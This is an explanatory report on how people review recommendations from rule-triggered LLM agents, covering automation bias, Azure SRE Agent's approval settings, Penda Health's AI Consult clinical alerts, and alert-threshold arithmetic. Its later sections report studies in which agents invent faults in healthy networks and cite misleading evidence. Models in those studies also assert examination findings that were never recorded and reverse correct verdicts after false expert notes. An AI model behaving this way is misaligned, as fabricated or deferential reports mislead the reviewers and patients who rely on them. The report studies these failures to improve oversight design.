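# Human review of recommendations from rule-triggered LLM agents: automation bias and how to design the review

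## Rule-triggered agents and the reviewer's job

Many organisations use software in which a large language model, a program that writes text in response to text, recommends an action and a person must approve it. Often a trigger rule, rather than a person, starts the process. A trigger rule is a condition set in advance, such as a machine running too hot, an invoice exceeding a set sum, or a customer completing the last field of a form. A rule-triggered agent is a system in which a trigger rule calls a language model to write a recommendation or propose an action. The review gate is the point at which a person must accept, change or reject the recommendation before it takes effect.

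Human review helps only if the reviewer stops wrong recommendations, and people do this less well than expected. Someone who works with a machine that is usually right tends to follow its output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s named this tendency automation bias. Researchers have studied it steadily since, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies from the past decade alone.

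### From alarm to action

Microsoft sells an agent called Azure SRE Agent that looks after software running on its Azure cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping such services running. One night-time example in Microsoft's documentation includes every step in the chain.

The process starts with measurements of how much memory a web service is using. At 3:47 a.m. the measurements trigger an alert, "High memory on prod-api", which calls the agent. The agent queries the monitoring records and finds memory at 94% after a two-hour climb. It finds no recent change to the software, and it retrieves a note that a restart fixed a similar fault in January. It posts a recommendation to restart the service, listing these findings as evidence above two buttons, Approve and Deny. The engineer presses Approve, the agent restarts the service, and memory falls to 42%.

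The trigger rule in this chain is fixed, so anyone can read it and work out when it will fire, but the model's contribution varies. Microsoft presents that as the advantage over an ordinary script, because the same symptom may lead to a restart on one night and to a larger machine on another. It is also why someone has to read the recommendation, since a restart may be the wrong repair even when the alarm went off correctly. In Microsoft's own example, the agent lists the January restart as support for another one. But a fault that comes back after a restart may point to a memory leak, a programming error that makes a program hold on to memory it no longer needs, and an engineer who knows the service might take the January restart as a reason to look for one.

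The same pattern appears in software development. GitHub (2026), which runs a platform for storing and sharing code, released a preview of agents that start when someone files a bug report or proposes a code change, or on a schedule. GitHub recommends that the agents submit their own changes as pull requests, which are proposals that a person can inspect before merging. It also allows direct write access, so this review is optional.

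Some developers use the word "agent" more strictly. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves it for systems in which the model controls the course of the work, and excludes programs that call a model for a single answer. The difference is small for the reviewer, who has to decide whether a drafted refund decision is right and should go ahead, regardless of whether it came from a single model call or an agent that ran twenty queries first.

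### Rules that call the agent and rules that call the reviewer

A second rule determines whether a person sees the recommendation at all. It is easy to confuse with the trigger rule, partly because products put the two side by side. In Azure SRE Agent, an administrator sets both in one form, the incident response plan. Filters for the incident's severity, type, affected service and words in the title determine which alerts call the agent. An autonomy setting in the same form determines, according to Microsoft, whether the agent acts alone or waits for a human.

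The two rules fail in different ways. Suppose the engineers are getting too many requests at night. They could raise the memory level at which the alert fires, but then more faults would go unnoticed until the service stops. Or they could let the agent restart services without asking. Every fault above the old level would still get a response, but nobody would review the wrong responses before they were carried out. Both changes reduce the number of requests, and someone who thinks of them as one "sensitivity" setting will not see that they carry different risks.

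Microsoft sets the agent to Review mode by default, so it asks before acting. Incident response plans and scheduled tasks, however, default to Autonomous mode, and the agent-wide setting applies only to plans and tasks that have no mode of their own. An administrator who remembers only the agent-wide default could easily assume that these plans and tasks require approval when they don't.

Even in Review mode, only some actions need approval. Commands that read information run immediately. Commands that change Azure resources wait for approval, and the product blocks deletions outright. Emails and chat messages go out without approval unless the administrator adds separate controls. Repeated failure can also be a reason to call the reviewer. According to Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents*, a trade-press summary of OpenAI's guide, OpenAI wants a person to step in when an action is high-risk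 or when the agent keeps failing at its task.

Microsoft advises customers to begin in Review mode, watch the recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch the triggers they "consistently approve" to Autonomous. This is sensible if reviewers checked the recommendations before approving them. But a reviewer who presses Approve without reading leaves the same record, so a run of approvals is weak evidence that review is no longer needed.

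### What a reviewer can repair

For any one case there are only a few possible outcomes.

| Trigger rule | Recommendation | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Right | Accepts | The right action goes ahead |
| Fires | Right | Rejects | Under-reliance: the right action comes late or never |
| Fires | Wrong | Accepts | Over-reliance: the wrong action goes ahead |
| Fires | Wrong | Rejects | The reviewer catches the error, and the problem still needs an answer |
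| Silent, with a real problem | None | Sees nothing | The problem continues unless someone notices it another way |
| Silent, with no problem | None | Sees nothing | Nothing needed doing |

False alarms fit into the first four rows. If the rule fires when nothing is wrong, the right recommendation is to take no action, and harm follows only if the model proposes a needless repair and the reviewer approves it.

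Two older terms describe the human mistakes in the table. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, defines a commission error (the third row) as following an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. An omission error (the fifth row) happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. The second term fits a little loosely here, because the people in Skitka's experiments had working gauges that could have shown them what the aid missed, while an engineer who is asleep because the alert did not fire has no gauges to look at. In many rule-triggered systems the omission is therefore part of the design, because the organisation stopped watching when it installed the rule.

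An example with invented figures shows how the rule, the model and the reviewer each affect the outcome. Suppose 1,000 real problems occur and the rule fires on 900 of them. The model gets 810 right and 90 wrong. The reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops, is 60%. The false rejection rate, the share of right recommendations that the reviewer stops, is 10%. Review therefore reduces the number of wrong actions that go ahead from 90 to 36. It also holds up 81 good recommendations to stop 54 bad ones, which may be well worthwhile if a wrong action wipes out a customer's account, but not if it causes a minute of downtime. A flawless reviewer would eliminate both the 36 wrong actions and the 81 false rejections, but could not help with the 100 problems that never triggered the rule.

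Failures can bypass the reviewer even when a rule fires. The agent may investigate an alert, wrongly conclude that nothing is wrong, and propose nothing. It may also do damage through an action that needs no approval, such as sending an email that contains false information. Other failures reach the reviewer but aren't visible in the text, as when a recommendation is correct about one fault but omits a second. A reviewer can correct this omission only by checking the system itself as well as what the model wrote about it.

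Rejecting a recommendation also has a downside for the reviewer. If the only choices are Approve and Deny, an engineer who presses Deny at four in the morning still has a failing service and no plan, while pressing Approve might end the incident. This gives the reviewer a reason to approve even without any bias.

### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this predicament in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they think people are unreliable. But Bainbridge pointed out that these designers still leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones.

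Bainbridge's arguments about skill and attention also apply to the review gate. People keep their knowledge of a process by using it, so experts who have only watched it for some years may have lost their expertise, and they usually have to take over when something unusual has happened. Experiments on vigilance had also shown that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a source on which almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the watching. She asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working, and the same question applies to trigger rules.

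The third argument concerns whether a human can do the check at all. If an organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the decision, it is unclear on what basis a human can decide which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. For language models, the argument is strong in some jobs and weak in others. An engineer can judge whether a restart makes sense, and uses the model to save time. A clerk who must approve a model's reading of a contract in a language the clerk does not know faces the task Bainbridge described. The review gate has one advantage over her control rooms, since the agent waits for an answer and a chemical reaction does not, although the fault that set off the alert continues during the wait.

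In the following decade, *Humans and Automation*, by Parasuraman and Riley, called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". These correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance at the gate. Meanwhile, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators studied airline pilots in cockpits where computers had taken over navigation and fault detection. Their paper *Automation Bias* traced both omission and commission errors to the habit of using the computer's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for a careful search of one's own (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there. A reviewer's sincere statement that the evidence looked fine may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

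Skitka tested whether automation causes these lapses or whether inattentive people would have missed the same events anyway. Students did a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid. Those with the aid did better overall, but they missed far more of the events it failed to flag than students without it. The aid was worth having, but it made people worse at the part of the job it did not cover.

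A separate line of research had looked at complacency, the poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, used attention to explain both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. The person attends to the manual tasks, which will not get done otherwise, and monitors the automated one less. Since the machine is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, and the habit grows. They argued that automation bias depends on similar processes: a person who follows wrong advice has often not looked at the evidence against it, or has looked without taking it in.

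Researchers still disagree about whether these are two phenomena or one. Romeo and Conti treat the terms as interchangeable, but they add that attention alone cannot explain the problem, because people also try to save mental effort when they make decisions. The more time and effort it takes to verify that the machine is right, the more undue trust people place in it. The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. If reviewers fail because they never check, then fewer interruptions and fewer competing tasks should help. If they check and then side with the machine anyway, those changes will do little, and the remedy has to change how they weigh what they see.

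### What informed review requires

A person can press Approve without reviewing the recommendation. To make an informed decision, the reviewer needs evidence, time, competence and the authority to refuse.

The reviewer has to see evidence besides the recommendation. In the memory example, the agent chose which findings to list, so an engineer who reads only that list can check whether the argument is consistent but not whether it left anything out. Links to the memory graph and the record of past incidents would let the engineer check for omissions, provided they open within seconds.

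The time reviewers have for each decision depends partly on how many decisions they are sent. AWS, in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It advises customers to reserve review for decisions that human judgement can change, and to give reviewers enough context within a defined time window. The window must also allow time for reviewers to get their bearings. Some of the operators Bainbridge describes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer just woken by an alert has had no such preparation. The organisation also has to decide what happens when the window closes without an answer, because review is not a gate if the action then goes ahead automatically.

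Competence means being able to do the task, or at least to recognise a bad result, without the agent. Reviewers lose it if they never do the task themselves. Bainbridge suggested letting operators work by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. By the same reasoning, a more reliable agent may require a larger budget for training reviewers.

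A reviewer needs authority, which organisations can easily mistake for a software permission. Azure SRE Agent lets only designated administrators approve actions, but to reject one, a reviewer also needs a supervisor who does not count rejections against them and somewhere to send the rejected case. AWS recommends escalation paths for when the first reviewer is unavailable, and a reviewer who is present but unsure could use the same route. Telling people that they are accountable seems to do little. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, instructions that made pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this correlation afterwards, and it gives employers no method for making reviewers feel accountable.

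## Choosing when the rule calls the agent

An engineer can write a trigger rule for memory use in one line because memory use is a single number, but a medical consultation has no such number. A clinic that wants a language model to check its clinicians' decisions has to decide when to run the check and which of the model's concerns justify an interruption. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, worked through these choices between 2019 and 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes what Penda built, including the versions that failed in testing. Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote the paper, and OpenAI paid for the study.

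### From decision trees to AI Consult

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a year as interns and then treat nearly every kind of illness. In 2019 and 2020 Penda built decision trees into its electronic medical record. These fixed sequences of conditions produced reminders for some common illnesses. Within 12 months, adherence to national guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though other quality programmes that Penda was running at the same time may explain part of the rise. The trees helped only with the illnesses they were written for, and large gaps remained in how clinicians took histories, made diagnoses and managed patients.

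A language model can comment on any case. The first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, had no trigger rule, so clinicians pressed a button and chose a topic to get feedback. Penda's quality team audited 100 outputs, rated 85 of them above neutral and found none unsafe. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a later review, reported harmful outputs that clinicians adopted.

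The main problem was that clinicians often didn't ask. Korom and colleagues put use at about 60% of visits. Obong'o and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months of 2024 and was 21.7% overall across 258,106 visits. They warned that overconfidence will undermine a tool people must ask for. A clinician who is sure of a wrong diagnosis sees no reason to press the button, so a request button is least likely to catch the mistakes clinicians are confident about.

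The second version, from January 2025, runs without a request. Its trigger rule fires whenever a clinician finishes typing in a key field of the record (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications) and moves to another. The software then sends the record of the visit so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical concerns, opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

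A fixed rule triggers the model in every visit, so the rule doesn't have to detect a problem. The colour the model chooses then determines whether anyone is interrupted.

AI Consult also differs from the restart example in the effect of inattention. An engineer who presses Approve without reading accepts the recommendation. A clinician at Penda already has a plan, and a red alert doesn't change it unless the clinician edits it. Ignoring the alert therefore means rejecting the advice, so under-reliance is the more likely failure.

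### Calling the model at the right moment

Penda first considered calling the model only when the clinician sent the patient somewhere else, such as the laboratory or the pharmacy. Testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take them back, so even correct advice could come too late to use. If the call comes too early, the model comments on notes that the clinician is still writing. Calling the model when the clinician leaves a field is a reasonable compromise, because the clinician has recorded something but may not yet have told the patient.

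This rule could cause repeated alerts. A clinician halfway through the clinical notes might get a red alert about an earlier field. Clicking to acknowledge it called the model again, this time on the half-written notes, which could bring another red alert to acknowledge. Korom and colleagues describe a "painful cycle" of clinically inappropriate pop-ups. Engineers ended it by no longer counting an acknowledgement as a trigger. The same precaution makes sense for any rule-triggered agent, so that a person's response to the agent does not by itself call it again.

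Older alerts without a language model have similar timing faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists a hospital pop-up that tells doctors to verify the medicines a patient takes at home. The pop-up appears when a doctor opens the task before the pharmacists have finished their part.

Live use exposed two more delays that testing had missed. As more clinicians used the tool at once, responses became too slow to arrive in time, and Penda had to rework the code to bring the average below three seconds. Speed was also a reason for choosing GPT-4o over slower models that reason at greater length. The other delay arose because the trigger depended on data entry, and some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Even an instant response was then too late, so Penda coached them to write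 during the visit.

### Setting the threshold

Penda set the boundary between yellow and red alerts mostly by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions. The tool had to give a red alert for a missing set of vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. At first, it also had to give one for missing details of the patient's history, and red alerts came too often. Korom and colleagues concede that these alerts were "not unreasonable", but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to document histories in a very different way, so Penda relaxed the threshold. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

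A threshold written in prose is harder to inspect than a numeric one such as "memory above 90%". Nobody can tell from the wording exactly how often red will appear, and a new model may apply the same words differently. Someone therefore has to recount how often each colour appears after every change of model or instructions.

A numerical threshold involves the same trade-off, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases contain a real problem, and a rule fires on 80% of those 50 and, wrongly, on 10% of the other 950. It produces 40 true alerts and 95 false ones, and misses 10 problems. Fewer than a third of its 135 alerts are real, even though the rule sounds accurate. The table compares this setting with a stricter and a looser one.

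| Threshold | Fires on real problems | Fires on other cases | True alerts | False alerts | Misses | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 20 | 61% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
| Loose | 90% | 20% | 45 | 190 | 5 | 19% |

As the rule gets looser, each additional problem found brings more false alerts. Moving from strict to middle finds 10 more problems and adds 76 false alerts, or about 8 for each problem. Moving from middle to loose finds only 5 more and adds 95 false alerts, or 19 for each. The best setting for a given job depends on how much harm a missed problem does compared with a wasted check.

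The share of alerts that are real also depends on how common problems are. If 200 of the 1,000 cases had a problem, the middle rule would give 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so two thirds of its alerts would be real. The same threshold can therefore work well in an emergency department but give too many false alerts in a routine clinic, where problems are less common.

Placing a model between the rule and the reviewer can raise the share of alerts that are real. Suppose the model examines the 135 alerts from the middle rule and dismisses 76 of the 95 false ones, but also 4 of the 40 true ones. The reviewer now receives 55 alerts, of which 36 are real, but 14 problems go unseen instead of 10. The reviewer can't tell the 4 wrongly dismissed alerts from cases in which nothing was wrong. AI Consult works roughly this way, with a trigger that fires on everything and a model that decides which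 cases get a pop-up.

### Alert fatigue

The arithmetic so far leaves out alert fatigue, which is when people pay less attention to alerts after getting many that did not matter. Alert fatigue can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive rule. If reviewers act on 90% of the 40 true alerts at the middle setting, they deal with 36 problems. The loose setting produces 45 true alerts, but reviewers will deal with fewer than 36 problems if the extra false alerts reduce the share they act on to below 80%.

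Hospitals have the best recent figures because their prescribing software shows so many rule-based warnings. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined the 101,492 drug allergy alerts that one large Alabama hospital showed to prescribers in 2023. There were about 11 alerts for each patient affected, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports 850,672 medication alerts in the same year, of which 98% were overridden.

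Many of these overrides were probably correct. In Alabama, 70% of the alerts concerned a drug that the patient had already received, and in 52% of all alerts the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Fewer than one alert in ten involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest fired because the prescribed drug belonged to a group related to the listed one. Masud and colleagues suggest that a rule that accounted for earlier doses might safely suppress more than half the alerts. Adding information to the rule is better than moving its threshold because it can remove false alerts while losing fewer true ones.

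But the prescribers also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. The difference would probably be larger if they had weighed each alert. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they anticipate false alerts and choose a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option. The most common recorded reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", so prescribers who chose it may not have taken any. Masud and colleagues could not separate sound overrides from habitual ones, and the override rate alone is not enough to do so.

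Override rates are not always high. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a much narrower warning, for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, and the rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the record showed earlier use of such painkillers, and about 4% otherwise. This alert is rarer than the allergy warnings, but it also gives prescribers information they are unlikely to have already, so the comparison can't show that fewer alerts alone would restore attention. The difference in override rates does show that clinicians can still weigh an alert when it is usually worth reading.

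Penda's tiers are meant to interrupt clinicians only in such cases. But when the study began, the model's first response was red in at least one category in about 45% of visits by clinicians who had the tool. Some of these clinicians complained of too many prompts.

### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

Penda also built a shadow mode, in which AI Consult ran and logged its responses but showed them to nobody. An organisation can use shadow mode before launch to count how many alerts a proposed threshold would produce, but not to learn how people will react to them. During the rollout, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran it in shadow mode for the other half, so Penda knew which alerts those clinicians would have received.

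Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on the alerts was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in at least one category was red. If a clinician corrects the problem, the model runs again and will probably return yellow or green, but the visit stays red if the clinician only acknowledges the alert.

In the shadow group, where clinicians saw no alerts, between 45% and 50% of visits started red, but only about 40% ended red. Some red responses evidently clear up as the clinician completes the record. Without this comparison group, Penda would have credited the tool with those corrections.

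In the first month the left in red rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts had almost no effect. Penda fixed the technical faults and then began a campaign in March 2025. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, managers followed up on unused advice, and clinicians received their own left in red rates and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% in the shadow group. The share of visits that started red also fell from 45% to 35% in the AI Consult group, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes.

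Ranking clinicians by their left in red rate is risky. The rate falls whenever a clinician follows the model's advice, even when the advice is wrong, so a manager who rewards a low rate may be rewarding automation bias. A high rate is also ambiguous, because clinicians may not have seen the alerts, may have clicked past them, or may have read them and disagreed for good reason.

For that reason, the independent ratings carry more weight. The study covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579. The paper lists 20,589 visits in the AI Consult group and OpenAI's account lists 20,859, so someone probably transposed two digits.) A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors,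 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering investigations. The tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits.

These reductions came with longer visits, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. The physicians looked for errors in the written record, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in, and two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found no significant reduction in treatment failure.

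The study compares AI Consult with no AI Consult, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the trigger. The trigger rule was already in place in the first month, but diagnostic errors fell by only 6% and treatment errors by 4%, reductions too small to distinguish from chance. This hints that good timing wasn't enough and that many clinicians also needed persuading to take the advice.

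### When the rule stays silent

A threshold strict enough to prevent alert fatigue will miss more problems, and people who have an alert system tend to overlook what it misses, as Skitka's students did in the simulated flights. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured this effect in 120 medical students in their last two years of study (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 2017). Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients, and every list of medicines contained one that was clearly dangerous for that patient. They could check a drug reference on the same screen.

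The students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases with no alert system, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% when the system failed to flag it. The researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the reference. In the cases where the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine, it also raised a false alert about a safe one, which may have distracted the students, so the missing alert may not account for the whole increase. Experienced prescribers might also do better than students.

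Lyell and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how many of the 50 problems in the invented example people would miss. Without any rule, they would miss about 25. With the middle rule, they would miss about 3 of the 40 that trigger an alert and 8 of the 10 that do not, or 11 in all. By the same calculation, though, people would miss more problems with a rule than without one if the rule fired on fewer than about 41% of real problems. That threshold is very uncertain, because no student worked with a system that was right in some fixed share of cases. It is more certain that a rule that misses many problems can do harm because people rely on it.

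Some reliance on silence is reasonable. The middle rule does not fire in 865 cases, and only 10 of these contain a problem, so silence lowers the chance of a problem from 5% to about 1%. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, use the term "AI Omission Trust" for the mistake of treating that 1% as zero, and argue that it grows as a system's reputation improves. They add that it leaves little trace, because an incident report will record that a clinician missed something but not that no alert appeared. Their paper is conceptual and has no new data, but both points follow from how alerts work.

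AI Consult's green tick shows how hard it is to design what clinicians see when the model has no concerns. The first interface displayed nothing in that case, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. The tick showed that the check had finished, but clinicians may also read it as meaning that the case is fine, which is a much stronger claim. Panel physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended in red for treatment, so those alerts were usually worth heeding, but they also found them in 34% of the visits that ended in green. A label such as "check complete" would be safer than a tick because it is less likely to suggest that the case is fine.

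### Calling the model only for exceptions

Penda calls the model several times in every visit because its clinicians' work is hard to reduce to fixed rules. Where rules can handle most of the work, software can follow them and call the model only when they fall short. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Agent-MD*. It runs long computer simulations, which they used to study how clay loses water as the air dries. Ordinary software runs each stretch of simulation, measures whether the amount of water has settled, and applies rules approved by a researcher to decide whether to continue or move to the next humidity. It asks for review only when those rules don't determine what to do, such as after an unfamiliar failure or when the records conflict about which saved file to resume from.

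At that point the software assembles the relevant evidence for a language model or a person. The model may recommend an action but cannot carry it out, and it may change only one setting, the length of the next stretch. Software checks each recommendation against the permitted actions, and riskier decisions go to a person. A cap limits the number of calls, and a guard prevents the fault that Penda had to fix by hand, in which one request for review sets off another.

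The system completed 120 rounds of simulation with one stop for review and no calls to the model. A rule limited how long the simulation could run at each humidity, but the software compared that limit with the total running time, including time spent at an earlier humidity, so it stopped a healthy simulation. When the researchers later gave the stored evidence to a model, it identified the mistake. It also handled a second stored case correctly, but two cases are too few to show how well it would diagnose others.

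This arrangement sends reviewers fewer routine requests, so approval fatigue is less likely. But it depends heavily on the rules detecting cases they can't handle. The misapplied limit was noticed because it happened to halt the work. An equally mistaken rule that let the work continue would not have called the model or a person. Wang and colleagues describe, for example, an old saved file that looked complete and had plausible labels but came from an earlier test run. A rule that checked only whether the file existed would have accepted it, and the error would have carried into every later stage. Anyone who adopts this design should therefore inspect a sample of the rounds that never stopped, as well as the few that did.

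## Why a correct trigger can still lead to a wrong recommendation

When a trigger rule fires at 90% memory, it shows only that memory use has reached 90%. The language model still has to work out why memory use rose, which repair would bring it down, and whether anyone needs to act, since a service may use that much memory every night while it makes backups. The model can get any of these wrong even when the rule works as intended.

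### When nothing needs fixing

Most tests of troubleshooting agents include a real fault in every case, so they can't show whether an agent is able to conclude that nothing is wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on written trouble tickets about eight emulated computer networks. Some tickets described a fault the researchers had introduced. Another 72 reported a fault, such as a connection that kept dropping, in a network the researchers had checked and found healthy.

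The agents diagnosed real faults well, with average scores of 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1. But on the healthy networks, they reported a fault in 11% to 24% of the runs in which they gave an answer. Their logs show they usually disproved the symptom in the ticket, then kept looking until they found a harmless feature of the network to name as the cause. The agent with the most diagnostic aids did this most often, perhaps because its playbooks gave it more things to find.

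The wording of the ticket also mattered. Claude Code, one of the three agents, reported nonexistent faults in 51% of its answered runs when the ticket expressed uncertainty about the cause but included details such as addresses and device names. Without those details, the figure was 74%, and about half of its runs ended with no answer. A trigger rule can provide more precise details than a worried user if its alert includes the exact measurement, machine and time, rather than only "service degraded".

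An agent can also produce misleading evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that test a connection on the wrong port, get a genuine failure, and treat it as a symptom of the fault they are investigating. A reviewer who sees "connection failed" in the evidence has little reason to doubt it. Even a correct diagnosis may be incomplete. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), which analysed 5,000 investigations, found that agents often named the right component without working out how the fault had spread between services. A reviewer who confirms only that the component is right may still approve the wrong repair.

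### How recommendations go wrong in use

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician review of 1,469 visits where the tool was in live use at Penda's clinics. The visits took place from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to get advice. The physicians judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, 37 of them with major safety concerns. Agweyu and colleagues report that in the later trial of the automatic version, experts rated 4.2% of 1,000 responses with red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The two groups of reviewers assessed different kinds of cases and answered different questions, so the lower rate in the trial doesn't show that the tool improved.

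Some errors happened because the model lacked context that clinicians in Nairobi have. It flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although the city is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where lower readings are normal. It read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision", but the clinicians use it for "fair general condition". It also suggested tests that the clinics could not run and medicines that were not on local lists.

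The physicians found invented or inaccurate content in 50 responses (3.4%). In one, the model stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, but the notes did not mention hydration. An invented negative finding like this is easy to miss because it looks like the result of an examination.

The same physicians judged 99% of the responses to be in line with local guidelines. This is compatible with 7.8% being rated harmful, since a model can recommend the standard treatment for an illness the patient does not have. The harm ratings are uncertain, because one evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns and a later audit found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. The model did not introduce those errors, but a clinician who asks for a second opinion and gets agreement has less reason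 to check again.

Recommendations can also depend on causal claims that the data do not support. The January restart in Microsoft's example shows little about why memory rose, because a restart empties memory whatever filled it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether models point out such gaps. He wrote six business scenarios in which two things occurred together but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. In one, a firm wrote reports 40% faster after adopting AI, but it had changed its workflow at the same time.

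Four models answered each of six scenarios ten times as an academic question and ten times as a request for management advice, giving 480 responses. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation. The models were cautious in 92–100% of the academic responses and 7–18% of the advisory ones. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, which asked how to judge the matter. The other five asked for a recommendation or for help presenting one, and only 1 of their 200 advisory responses was cautious.

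Rule-triggered agents usually get this kind of request, because they are instructed to propose a remedy. When Okumura asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", 73–100% of the responses were cautious, so the models could recognise the problem. Asking the model for alternative causes before its recommendation reaches the reviewer may therefore help. But the evidence was inadequate in all six scenarios, so we can't tell from this experiment whether asking models to reconsider would also make them doubt well-supported causes.

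### When the model builds on a false claim

The alert is often the first thing the model reads, and the model may try to explain it without checking whether it is true. Two experiments tested how often this happens by giving models false claims, but their results differ on which claims are the most dangerous.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models inspect short pieces of code for security flaws. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The study used 916 pairs of vulnerable code and its repaired version, and covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 inspections. Liu and Gao kept the code the same and changed the notes. They tested a false assurance that the vulnerable version contained a safety check it lacked, and a false alarm that the repaired version was missing the check. They compared each with true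 notes about the same operations.

False assurances significantly reduced the detection of real flaws in five of the eleven configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they improved it in two configurations, apparently because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When prompted to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances, which suggests that it could usually identify a false assurance but seldom checked unless prompted.

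This suggests that for a rule-triggered agent, the reassuring details around an alert need at least as much checking as the alert itself. In the memory example, the agent found no recent change to the software. If an engineer made a change that the log didn't record, the model may treat "no recent change" as a fact and rule out the true cause.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge whether another agent has completed a task, and that can run code, query databases and inspect files to do so. Each judge gave a verdict, then judged the same work again with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed it and reached the opposite verdict. Across four models and five datasets, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts when given a false note.

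In one case, a judge without the false note in its instructions confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records into a database. With the note, the judge ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates the migration was completed successfully", but then deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed. For the two Claude models in the study, 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals followed this pattern. More investigation would not have helped in those cases, because the judge already had the right answer.

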